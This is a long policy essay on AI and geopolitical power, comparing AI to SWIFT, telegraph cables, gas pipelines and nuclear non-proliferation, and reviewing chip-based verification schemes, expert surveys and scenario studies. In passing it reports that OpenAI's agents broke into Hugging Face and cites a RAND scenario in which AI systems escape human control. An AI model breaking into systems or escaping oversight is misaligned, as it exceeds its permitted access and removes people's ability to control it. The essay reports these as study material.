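The next trend Drezner describes is US pressure on allies. Allies have often given in, which makes them tempting targets, but the United States needs their help to pressure others effectively. Its sanctions on Russia in 2022 did much more damage because European and Pacific allies also froze Russian assets. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, attacked the use of financial networks and supply chains for coercion in a speech at Davos. Drezner admits that allies may never act on their plans to reduce their dependence.

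Washington has also increased its demands without winning more concessions. The talks that produced the 2015 agreement with Iran dealt only with its nuclear programme. In 2018 the Trump administration made 12 demands, eight of them on other matters. Drezner judges that the memorandum the two countries reached in June 2026 fell short of those demands and even of the 2015 terms. His broader claim, that America's success rate has hardly changed as it has applied more pressure, is less secure because he supports it with his own 2019 article, which predates the exclusion of Russian banks. A success rate also leaves out governments that change course because they fear being cut off, and he considers this kind of influence the most valuable.

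Drezner thinks the most important trend is that rivals, above all China, are building their own networks. China invested more in financial independence after the United States sanctioned Hong Kong's leaders in 2020. Most of its networks are still tiny by comparison, but Drezner warns that networks can change suddenly, so their current size is a poor guide to their prospects.

Russia's gas pipelines are his example of a hub that failed. Before 2022, officials in Moscow, Brussels and Washington all thought the pipelines gave Russia power over Europe. Once the war began, Europe found other suppliers at considerable cost, and Russia could not send the gas elsewhere without new pipelines that would take at least a decade to build. Less than a year into the war, the International Energy Agency concluded that it had left Russia with a much weaker position in world energy trade.

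The strongest reply to Drezner is that leaving a hub is expensive, and he accepts much of this argument. Farrell and Newman warned in 2025 that allies would hesitate to leave American networks because of the short-term cost. The United States has used the dollar as a weapon for two decades, yet the move away from it remains slow and marginal. Cryptocurrencies, which some people promoted as an alternative to the dollar, have strengthened its role.

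### When a hub is most powerful

Both sides of this argument fit a simple condition. A country has reason to stay with a hub as long as

pL < c

where p is the chance each year that it will lose access, L is what the loss would cost it, and c is the extra yearly cost of relying on an alternative. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $40 billion and an alternative would cost it $1 billion a year. It should stay if it puts the risk below 2.5 per cent. Each time the hub's controller excludes somebody, the country may raise its estimate of p. Each time a trading partner joins the alternative, c falls. If c fell to $500 million, the country would leave at a risk of only 1.25 per cent, and its departure would lower the cost for the next one.

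This is why a hub may keep nearly all its users for years and then lose many of them quickly. The condition leaves out the fact that banks choose their own payment systems and would bear only part of the national loss. A government that wants them to leave the hub may have to pay them or order them to.

A hub should be most powerful before it has been used against anyone, when p still looks small and nobody has paid for an alternative. The cases support this best for surveillance, since people speak freely only on a network they trust. Iran also had no time to prepare for its SWIFT cutoff in 2012, while Russia had eight years' warning before its own in 2022. But the state using the hub also gets better at using it. Drezner notes that American officials were once reluctant to use financial networks against other states and have since built the institutions to do it well. For some years, their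 growing skill may outweigh their targets' preparations.

How long the power then lasts depends mostly on how easy it is to find an alternative. Europe replaced most Russian gas quickly because other countries already sold gas. Germany could not replace its cables in 1914 because long-distance radio was still too weak. SWIFT's power has lasted longest after its first use as a weapon, because an alternative needs thousands of other banks to join as well as working technology.

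### What AI services share with each network

AI data centres most resemble the telegraph. Both cost a great deal before they earn anything, and both depend on inputs from very few places: gutta-percha for the telegraph and advanced lithography machines for data centres. Companies build them where customers can pay, so governments that want one elsewhere have to contribute, as the British Empire's governments did in the Pacific and the EU is doing with its gigafactories. American export licences also resemble the British cable terms, since both set out in advance what the supplier's government may do to foreign users. But cutting off chip exports takes longer to have an effect than cutting a cable, because a country can keep using the chips it already has.

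Open-weight models are more like the internet. Anyone can use the internet's protocols without permission, but most people reach one another through a few large companies. Similarly, anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people have the 15 or more H200 chips needed to run it, so the rest have to use a hosting company. If the hosts are mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, users of an open Chinese model could still be exposed to orders from the US government.

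A closed model that its developer runs as a service allows the same surveillance and denial as SWIFT. But a hospital can change its AI supplier even if no other hospital does, whereas a bank needs the network its partners use. In this respect closed models are more like Russian gas, and repeated cut-offs could drive customers away sooner than exclusions from SWIFT have. Customers would switch fastest on tasks where the frontier premium is low.

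That difference from SWIFT may not last. Companies are starting to give AI agents tasks that involve other companies, such as ordering parts or settling invoices. If those agents came to identify and pay one another through one developer's system, a company could no longer switch to another developer on its own, because its customers' agents would still be using the old system.

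## Nuclear weapons and the non-proliferation regime

Nuclear weapons have given power to the few states that possess them, whereas telegraph cables and SWIFT gave their controllers power because nearly everyone used them. Physicists have understood the basic designs of nuclear weapons for decades. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of bombs to design one from published sources, and they produced a credible design. Yet 81 years after the first nuclear test, only nine states have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

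Many proposals for governing AI draw on the history of nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison object that AI, unlike a bomb, has uses across the whole economy. Hatz answers that it is still useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

### The plan of 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the United Nations with a plan for abolishing national nuclear arsenals. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled uranium and other raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States, then the only state with atomic bombs, would have given them up once the controls were working. No state could have used a Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans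 to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

Hatz reports two explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War hostility, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The order of the steps supports the second explanation, because the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own weapons work while the United States still had bombs, and American scientists would have kept their experience of building them. A proposal to freeze AI development at today's levels would put China in a similar position.

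### The bargain of 1968

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested a device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, and so accepted a ban on acquiring nuclear weapons that exempts five governments.

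The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members do not divert civilian material to bombs. Its inspectors concentrate on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. They measure, seal and film it. The agency's reference quantity for one bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret enrichment programme. Until then they had visited only the sites Iraq declared. The agency has since sought wider access, but each state must agree to it separately.

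Exporting countries added their own controls. In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporters soon formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which makes inspections a condition of nuclear exports. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think the exporters' first motive was to compete commercially on equal terms. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

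The United States also promised to defend countries such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which reduced their need for nuclear weapons of their own. In the 1970s it stopped a South Korean weapons programme by threatening to withdraw that protection.

Scholars differ on which of these measures mattered most. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues give most weight to the superpowers' own interests. The treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapons away from everyone else. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro emphasise alliances, because a reliable ally can remove a threatened state's reason to build a bomb. These explanations are compatible, since a superpower that wanted few nuclear states could both protect its allies and discipline them. Inspections and supplier controls have mostly slowed proliferation and made cheating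 harder to hide. Vaynman and Volpe cite Iran, which found concealment much harder because it had already accepted inspections.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. All four faced enemies and doubted that they could rely on anyone else for protection. North Korea also shows that a poor and isolated state can get the bomb if its rulers are willing to make the sacrifices. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990 as the threats near its borders receded. These cases suggest that controls on supply slow a determined state, and that fewer states seek the bomb when they feel safe. This is discouraging for efforts to limit the spread of AI, because governments will want it for their hospitals and tax offices however safe they feel.

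The bargain is now under strain. In May 2026 the conference that reviews the treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Negotiators had already removed any mention of North Korea's weapons from the text. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) explains that the deadlock was over Iran. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three main parts of the bargain. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. But no state has joined the nine nuclear-armed states since North Korea's first test in 2006.

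### Why a small arsenal is enough

The United States and Russia held 90 per cent of the world's 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported by Geo News. If the two countries split that share equally, the concentration index would be about 0.4, the same as if 2.5 states held equal shares of all warheads. However, the index has very little bearing on whether a state can deter an invasion.

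James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the Perry World House and RAND collection, points out that a nuclear missile can destroy a city without first defeating the army that defends it. A weak state therefore needs only enough weapons to strike back after an attack. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945 such a state would have needed a great power as an ally. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where strength decides, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where the side that cares more may accept a higher risk. North Korea's near-equality is limited to security. Its weapons have not made it rich or given it much say in the rules of world trade.

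Fearon doubts that AGI, a term he uses for anything from current models to superintelligence, would end this protection. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine and mobile launcher at about the same time, and could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country instead of using a missile. The point about rehearsal is persuasive, because even a very capable AI system would have no test data for estimating the chance of success. His argument is less reassuring about the years a state might need to put its countermeasures in place. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so one who wrongly thinks a rival is about to escape deterrence might still attack first.

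### Chips compared with fissile material

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Kilograms of fissile material for each bomb | Advanced chips, but fewer each year for the same ability |
| Ease of copying | A stolen design still needs fissile material | A stolen model needs only chips to run on |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity and medicine | Uses in most of the economy |
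| Visibility to inspectors | Specialised plants and measurable material | Large data centres, whose purpose is hard to see |
| Value of second place | Enough to deter invasion | Enough for many tasks, perhaps not for cyber defence |

The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than that of uranium, which companies mine on several continents. ASML's monopoly is a clear counterexample to Vaynman and Volpe's claim that AI lacks the chokepoints that rare materials or specialised factories create. They are more convincing on the limits of denying chips. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, while nobody knows of a fixed minimum amount of computation for a given AI ability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, apparently came close to GPT-5's performance with far less computation. Chip controls can therefore delay a country's access to the frontier, but they cannot permanently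 deny it any particular ability. But operators replace chips every few years, whereas enriched uranium lasts indefinitely, so a chip supplier keeps its leverage over past customers.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that governing the frontier as it moves would be enough, because those with the most compute could use their better models to defend against older ones. But better models help only if defenders use them in time, as the open-weight attacks on Firefox showed.

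Nuclear weapons and AI differ most in how easily they can be copied. Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and expects ideas about AI to leak at a similar rate. But someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium after stealing the designs.

Vaynman and Volpe reject an "IAEA for AI" because of AI's civilian value. They argue that countries could tolerate inspectors in nuclear power stations because inspectors learn little there about a country's armed forces. To check an AI model, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how people use it, which would expose commercial and military secrets.

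Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, is more hopeful. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors who know how many chips a company has can ask it to account for how they were used. Governments could then try to reduce "dark compute", the unaccounted-for capacity, to an acceptable level. He concedes that such checks could not cover many small systems. Both sides may be right about different rules. Counting chips could show that nobody is secretly training a very large model, but it could not show whether a declared model will plan deliveries or air strikes. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on military uses.

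### Whether AI has an equaliser

A state does not deter rivals merely by having the second-best AI model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the closest equivalent to nuclear deterrence, "mutual assured AI malfunction". It argues that if each power could sabotage the others' AI infrastructure, none would risk trying to dominate the rest. This could favour weaker states, since damaging a data centre takes far less skill than training a frontier model.

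The threat of sabotaging a rival's AI development is much weaker than a nuclear threat, because companies can rebuild a data centre or spread their work over several. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites did not stop American developers from releasing better models. The victim of a secret cyber attack may also not know whom to punish. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the basic game sabotage is each side's best choice whatever its rival does. A later version adds dangers that both sides would share, such as misuse of AI, which could make cooperation on non-proliferation possible.

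Few countries have the kind of leverage the Netherlands has over lithography, and nothing in AI yet protects a weak state the way nuclear weapons protect North Korea. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons also limit what a country leading in AI could do to a nuclear-armed rival. The 184 UN members without nuclear weapons have this protection only if an ally provides it.

### Joint projects and supplier clubs

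Some researchers want to revive the 1946 idea of shared control and apply it to the most advanced AI work. They often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which states would jointly fund very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. It proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and calls a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

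In that partnership the United States would probably hold most of the power, because it has the leading developers and most of the compute. Its allies would gain access to models and perhaps some votes. China would have even less reason to cooperate than the Soviet Union had in 1946, when Baruch at least offered it membership. If China did join, power would depend on who approved training runs and distributed the models. The country hosting the clusters could seize them if the project broke up. Members would have to verify that nobody was training a frontier model elsewhere, including at military sites, and that nobody had taken home a copy of the shared model.

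*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would limit AI development instead of pooling it. A technical body would maintain the limits, and an Executive Council would approve inspections of suspected violations. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Baruch had tried to stop great powers from vetoing punishments, but the Soviet Union rejected his proposal. A veto makes it easier for great powers to join, but it also lets any one of them stop the technical body from tightening a limit that proves too loose.

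O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also reviews, resembles the bargain in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and jointly restrict supplies to countries outside the group. The states that control chip supply could therefore deny access. Critics fear that such a club would create or deepen divisions between countries, a complaint that many also make about the nuclear regime. Members would have to check one another's developers and prevent resale of chips. Recipients would also need a way to check that they were getting the promised benefits, since slow progress on disarmament shows how easily the stronger party can neglect its side of the bargain.

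Vaynman and Volpe want a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put a digital marker in military systems or run them on distinctive hardware, and share technology with allies only if they accept the same rules. Inspectors would have to confirm that military systems carried the marker and that unmarked systems were civilian. This might work with a few large manufacturers but would be much harder with Ukraine's hundreds of drone makers, and any army at war has a strong reason to hide its weapons.

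### Guarantees and vetoes built into chips

Aarne and Petrie propose building some of the checking into the hardware. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could certify that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a larger run until the model had passed safety tests.

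One use would be a system of mutual vetoes. In the simplest version, AI chips would need regularly renewed operating licences, and each bloc of states could disable much of the others' compute by withholding licences. A narrower veto would cover only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments, but would be harder to build. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the vetoes often, but a state that was falling behind could threaten to do so unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology.

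This mechanism would bring blocs closer than sabotage would to the near-equality of nuclear states, because a bloc with few chips would have as strong a veto as a bloc with many. But the leader would have to agree to install it, whereas North Korea built its bombs against the wishes of every great power. A country that could make its own chips could also leave the system gradually by producing chips without guarantee processors.

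The "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would control the rules. Every approver would have to sign a change cryptographically before the chips accepted it. Smaller states might have to share one signature, although countries that make essential chipmaking equipment could bargain for their own. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using an old version. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, a majority might extend the existing ones. Without that option, a state that had secretly removed the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign and leave its rivals' chips locked.

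An international body would register AI chips, data centres, chip factories and chipmaking machines, and inspect a random selection of them. It would also test some newly made devices for tampering. If it tests a fraction p of the devices and n of them are compromised, the chance that at least one of the compromised devices is in the sample is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing one device in 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device if 1,000 are compromised, about 10 per cent if 100 are, and 0.1 per cent if only one is. Training a large model in secret would take many compromised chips, but a thief might need only one to extract an existing model. Sampling alone therefore gives little protection against theft. The plan adds cameras, inspectors inside factories and random allocation of chips to customers.

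Governments that distrust each other could design the hardware together, so that each could check it for hidden flaws. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists jointly tested seismic methods for verifying a limit on the size of nuclear tests.

Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model of two rivals to ask whether states would keep such an agreement. The value of keeping it is 1, and the value of either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is 0. If V is the value of winning, d the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, cheating does not pay as long as

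V(1 − d)w < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (V = 1.5) and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent (d = 0.1). The agreement then holds if a state's chance of winning (w) is below 74 per cent. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 56 per cent. These values are guesses, but the model shows why Fearon's argument matters. If the winner could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed loser, V might be only 1.1. With the same risk of catastrophe, even a state that was certain to win would do better to keep the agreement than to cheat.

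Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement based on verification to be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. Under verification, a state that detected cheating could immediately stop complying too, whereas chips that enforced the rules would continue to restrict it while the cheating state pulled ahead.

The first version may serve only one government, since the United States could require such hardware on exported chips without any international agreement. It can now refuse a Malaysian data centre its next shipment, but with operating licences it could also switch off the chips already there. Aarne and Petrie mention that letting a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states would guard against this kind of abuse, because all of those states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped working.

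## What surveys and scenario studies expect

Whoever approves operating licences for chips would be most powerful in a world where only a few states could make advanced chips and models. Foreign-policy experts are almost evenly divided over whether the world will be like that in 2035.

### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

Brandt and Segal collected 362 survey responses for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* between 30 April and 16 June 2026. They emailed invitations to individual and corporate members of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) and to the Council of Councils, an international network of foreign-policy institutes. Of the respondents, 237 completed every section and 119 answered only the first two, which covered the main forecasts and the events that might change them.

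Respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, made each main forecast by moving a slider from 0 to 100. The capability slider runs from two or three actors able to build frontier systems (0) to dozens able to do so independently (100). The governance slider runs from common rules with enforcement (0) to a competing framework in each major country (100). Respondents had to consider the frontier as it would be in 2035, not today's best models.

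Among respondents, 46 per cent expected AI capability to become concentrated and 54 per cent expected it to diffuse. Only 10 per cent gave a score between 40 and 60, so most had a definite view. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that the two camps disagree about scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters. If these laws hold, frontier models will remain expensive and few developers will be able to build them. The other camp expects better algorithms or chips to make frontier models smaller and cheaper.

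Both camps could be right about the technology, because the computation needed for a given ability can fall every year while the leaders spend more to build more capable models. One respondent may picture dozens of countries with models far better than today's, while another pictures three companies well ahead of them, and both could be describing the same world. Brandt and Segal accept that respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently.

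Respondents agreed much more about rules. More than 80 per cent expected governance to be more fragmented than coherent, and 52 per cent scored its coherence below 30 out of 100. CFR combined the two sliders into four futures, and most respondents fell into the two without common rules: "Contested Hegemony", which has few frontier producers, and "Fragmented Multipolarity", which has many. Fewer than one in five expected "Regulated Bipolarity" or "Inclusive Governance", the futures with coherent rules.

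Respondents also judged how seven events would change their forecasts if they happened within three years.

| Event | Effect on frontier capability | Effect on governance |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source model matches the frontier | Over 65%: more diffused | – |
| Developing countries train frontier models on shared compute | Over 65%: more diffused | – |
| A state takes over a leading AI company | Over 60%: more concentrated | – |
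| Serious AI accident | Over 60%: more concentrated | Over 70%: more coherent |
| Binding international treaty | 43%: more concentrated | Over 70%: more coherent |
| Conflict between the United States and China | 53%: more concentrated | 53%: more fragmented |
| Large protests against AI | 54%: little effect | 44%: more coherent |

Brandt and Segal were surprised that so many respondents thought a treaty would concentrate capability, and suggest they had nuclear arms control in mind. The comparison is reasonable, because the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them.

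After the survey closed, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an early test of the expectation about accidents. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have not adopted common rules with enforcement. This suggests that a moderately serious accident is not enough to produce such rules, though a few months is too short a time to refute a forecast for 2035.

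Of these respondents, 68 per cent expected the productivity gains from AI to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors. If the people who answered this question held the same views on capability as the whole sample, at least 22 per cent (54 + 68 − 100) expected many frontier producers but concentrated gains. For developing countries to benefit, 64 per cent thought developers would have to fundamentally change how they build AI, towards models that need less data, energy and compute.

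Three-quarters of respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and nearly 70 per cent thought frontier AI companies would gain the most. Most respondents had probably answered before the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, which the company did within hours. The survey closed four days after the order.

### Who answered, and which way the scale runs

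Scores from the survey are easy to misread because the questionnaire and the results use opposite scales. High scores mean diffusion and fragmentation in the questionnaire, but Brandt and Segal treat them as concentration and coherence in the results. For example, they report an average governance score of 32 as low coherence, although 32 on the original slider would be fairly coherent. They say they oriented their charts for readability, so they probably reversed the scores deliberately.

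The age groups provide a partial check. Concentration was the forecast of 61 per cent of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 53 per cent of the 64 aged 50 to 64, and 32 per cent of the 95 aged 65 or over. Together that makes

(0.61 × 65 + 0.53 × 64 + 0.32 × 95) / 224 ≈ 0.46

which matches the overall result. The figures are therefore consistent with one another, although they would also match if Brandt and Segal had mislabelled both sets. In that case 54 per cent would have expected concentration, and the experts would still be almost evenly split. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But the age gap would point the other way, with older respondents expecting concentration.

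The gap between the youngest and oldest of these groups is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. It could reflect profession as much as age, since a retired diplomat and a working engineer may have learned about AI in very different ways. People aged 65 or over made up 41 per cent of those who gave their age, but giving the three groups equal weight would raise the share expecting concentration only to 49 per cent. About 1 per cent of respondents were under 35.

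Geography is a more serious limit. Of the 232 people who gave information about themselves, 84 per cent were in North America, 5 per cent in Europe and 3 per cent (about seven people) in East Asia and the Pacific. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and the rest of Asia each accounted for less than 1 per cent. On a five-point scale, 73 per cent of respondents rated their knowledge of international relations at 4 or 5, while 39 per cent rated their knowledge of AI that highly. Brandt and Segal do not claim that the sample is representative. The survey is useful evidence of what the American foreign-policy community expects, but a poor guide to expectations in Beijing or Delhi.

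### Carnegie's four scenarios

Scenarios can show why an assumption leads to an outcome, which surveys leave out. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published four scenarios for middle powers. They combined fast or slow frontier progress with a large or small frontier premium, and named the four scenarios Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

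In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that rivals cannot easily copy, because large amounts of compute bring big gains and developers have learned to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its models pull further ahead of China's. National security agencies then press for tighter limits on who may use the best models. American companies and the US government gain most. Some allied governments may negotiate access, and countries that supply something essential, as the Netherlands does with lithography machines, can bargain for it. Most other countries must use weaker models.

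The other three combinations of speed and premium would probably distribute the gains differently. If progress is fast but rivals copy it quickly, suppliers have little power to withhold AI, and the countries that can reorganise their companies, public services and defences fastest gain most. If progress is slow and the premium is large, the leading suppliers can still choose their customers, but everyone else has more time to bargain or build an alternative. If progress is slow and the premium is small, AI becomes more like electricity, and countries with many engineers and flexible businesses gain most, regardless of who trained the models.

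Winter-Levy acknowledges that the speed of AI progress and the size of the leader's advantage are not fully independent, because heavy spending on compute may increase both. Fast progress with a large advantage, and slow progress with a small one, are therefore more likely than the mixed cases.

Because the premium varies with the task, a country can also be in two of these worlds at once, which is one reason to accept Winter-Levy's advice that a position at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future. Such a position gives a country the most protection in the future where exclusion would be especially harmful.

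### RAND's eight scenarios

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) imagined more extreme outcomes. They defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, and assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world. After interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, they chose scenarios for their possible impact rather than their probability.

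| Who gains power | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | **Coalition of democracies:** allies adopt AGI quickly and deny chips to rivals | **The New '90s:** Washington takes control of AGI, and rivals are over a year behind |
| Its adversaries | **Cold War 2:** AGI stays expensive, but China draws level | **Authoritarian Advantage:** AGI suits surveillance and central control |
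| Neither | **The Wild Frontier:** AGI is cheap, and states cannot stop its spread | **The AGI Coup:** AI systems escape human control |
| Nobody, because development stops | **The Corked Bottle:** an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers evade | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China fears falling behind for ever and risks war |

Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor, but their grid doesn't support this, because each of the four outcomes appears in both the centralised and decentralised columns. The outcomes depend more on other assumptions. In The New '90s, for example, AI is better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so Washington decides to take control. In the coalition scenario, attack and defence stay balanced, so the United States can let companies and allies use AGI widely.

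Pavel and colleagues class both Cold War 2 and The Wild Frontier as decentralised scenarios, but the two differ in how much AGI costs to build. In Cold War 2 it is too expensive for nearly everyone except the United States and China, so production is centralised in those two countries. Only The Wild Frontier has the dozens of producers that many of CFR's respondents expect.

The Corked Bottle gives a reason to doubt those respondents' confidence that an accident would lead to cooperation. In this scenario, a malfunction damages important infrastructure and frightens governments into signing a treaty. The rules look coherent on paper, but the two most important signatories, the United States and China, secretly break them because inspections are patchy and neither trusts the other.

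### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, want American officials to state the assumptions behind their policies. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman 2026; reprinted in full by Kritik Bakis 2026), describes eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions. The questions are whether AI progress will reach superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

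| Progress and copying | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | An arms race whose winner may keep its lead | The United States stands alone |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Rapid spread to many actors | A brief American lead |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | A long contest of innovation | A comfortable American lead |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | A contest to spread systems abroad | AI resembles earlier technologies, and open models dominate |

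Whether production stays centralised depends mostly on how easy AI is to copy. How advanced AI becomes determines how much the leader gains, and whether China chooses to race affects whether the leader has a serious rival. The essay shows how much policy depends on these factors. Export controls, for example, are most useful when AI is hard to copy. When AI is limited and easy to copy and China is racing, they bring less benefit and could even damage American efforts to win foreign customers.

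China's choice could change, however. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, so the two superintelligence worlds in which China holds back would probably not last. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley.

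How easily others can catch up with the leaders in AI matters in all these studies. CFR's respondents disagree about it, the size of Carnegie's frontier premium depends partly on it, and several of RAND's scenarios differ on it. The best open models have lately been about three to six months behind the frontier on general ability, which would normally count as easy catch-up. But a lead of a few months could become very important if AI began to improve itself.

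The belief that being first to AGI is decisive can affect policy before anyone knows whether it is true. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six exercises in which participants advised a fictional American president. They first heard that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

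Real politicians use the same reasoning. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race based on this expectation endangers the United States itself. They would rather make the country's AI industry resilient, much as steps to stabilise the nuclear rivalry made the Cold War less dangerous.

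### The argument for a single centre

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order in which one agency makes decisions at the highest level. The agency could be a world government, a dominant state or an AI system, and it need not be tyrannical. It could control the production of AI, access to it and the rules for it.

The argument that AI could lead to a singleton starts with AI systems taking over AI research, so that each generation helps to build a better one sooner. The leader's advantage would then grow faster than others could copy it. The leader would use its better AI to dominate the economy, intelligence and weapons, and finally prevent anyone else from catching up.

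Suppose AI capability doubles in T months, and each later doubling takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

T(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, 20 doublings take about 59 months, compared with 20 years at a constant pace. A rival three months behind starts with less than a 20 per cent disadvantage. The leader is about 3.3 times as capable as the rival after its tenth doubling and about 180 times as capable after its twentieth, although the rival is still only three months behind. The calculation is not evidence that doublings would get shorter, or that they would keep getting shorter through all 20.

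### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI agents already do a lot of programming, which is a large part of AI research, and the number of code changes they make on GitHub has risen fast, by Microsoft's count. Some of that work has probably helped developers build better models.

Progress at the frontier has nevertheless been steady since September 2024, as measured by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. If AI-led research were already strongly accelerating itself, the index should be rising faster each year. It is not, which is evidence against a runaway process so far. The evidence is weak because a steady rise in points may hide faster growth in real ability, and faster research takes time to show up in released models. AI help may also be offsetting a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred as the easier improvements ran out.

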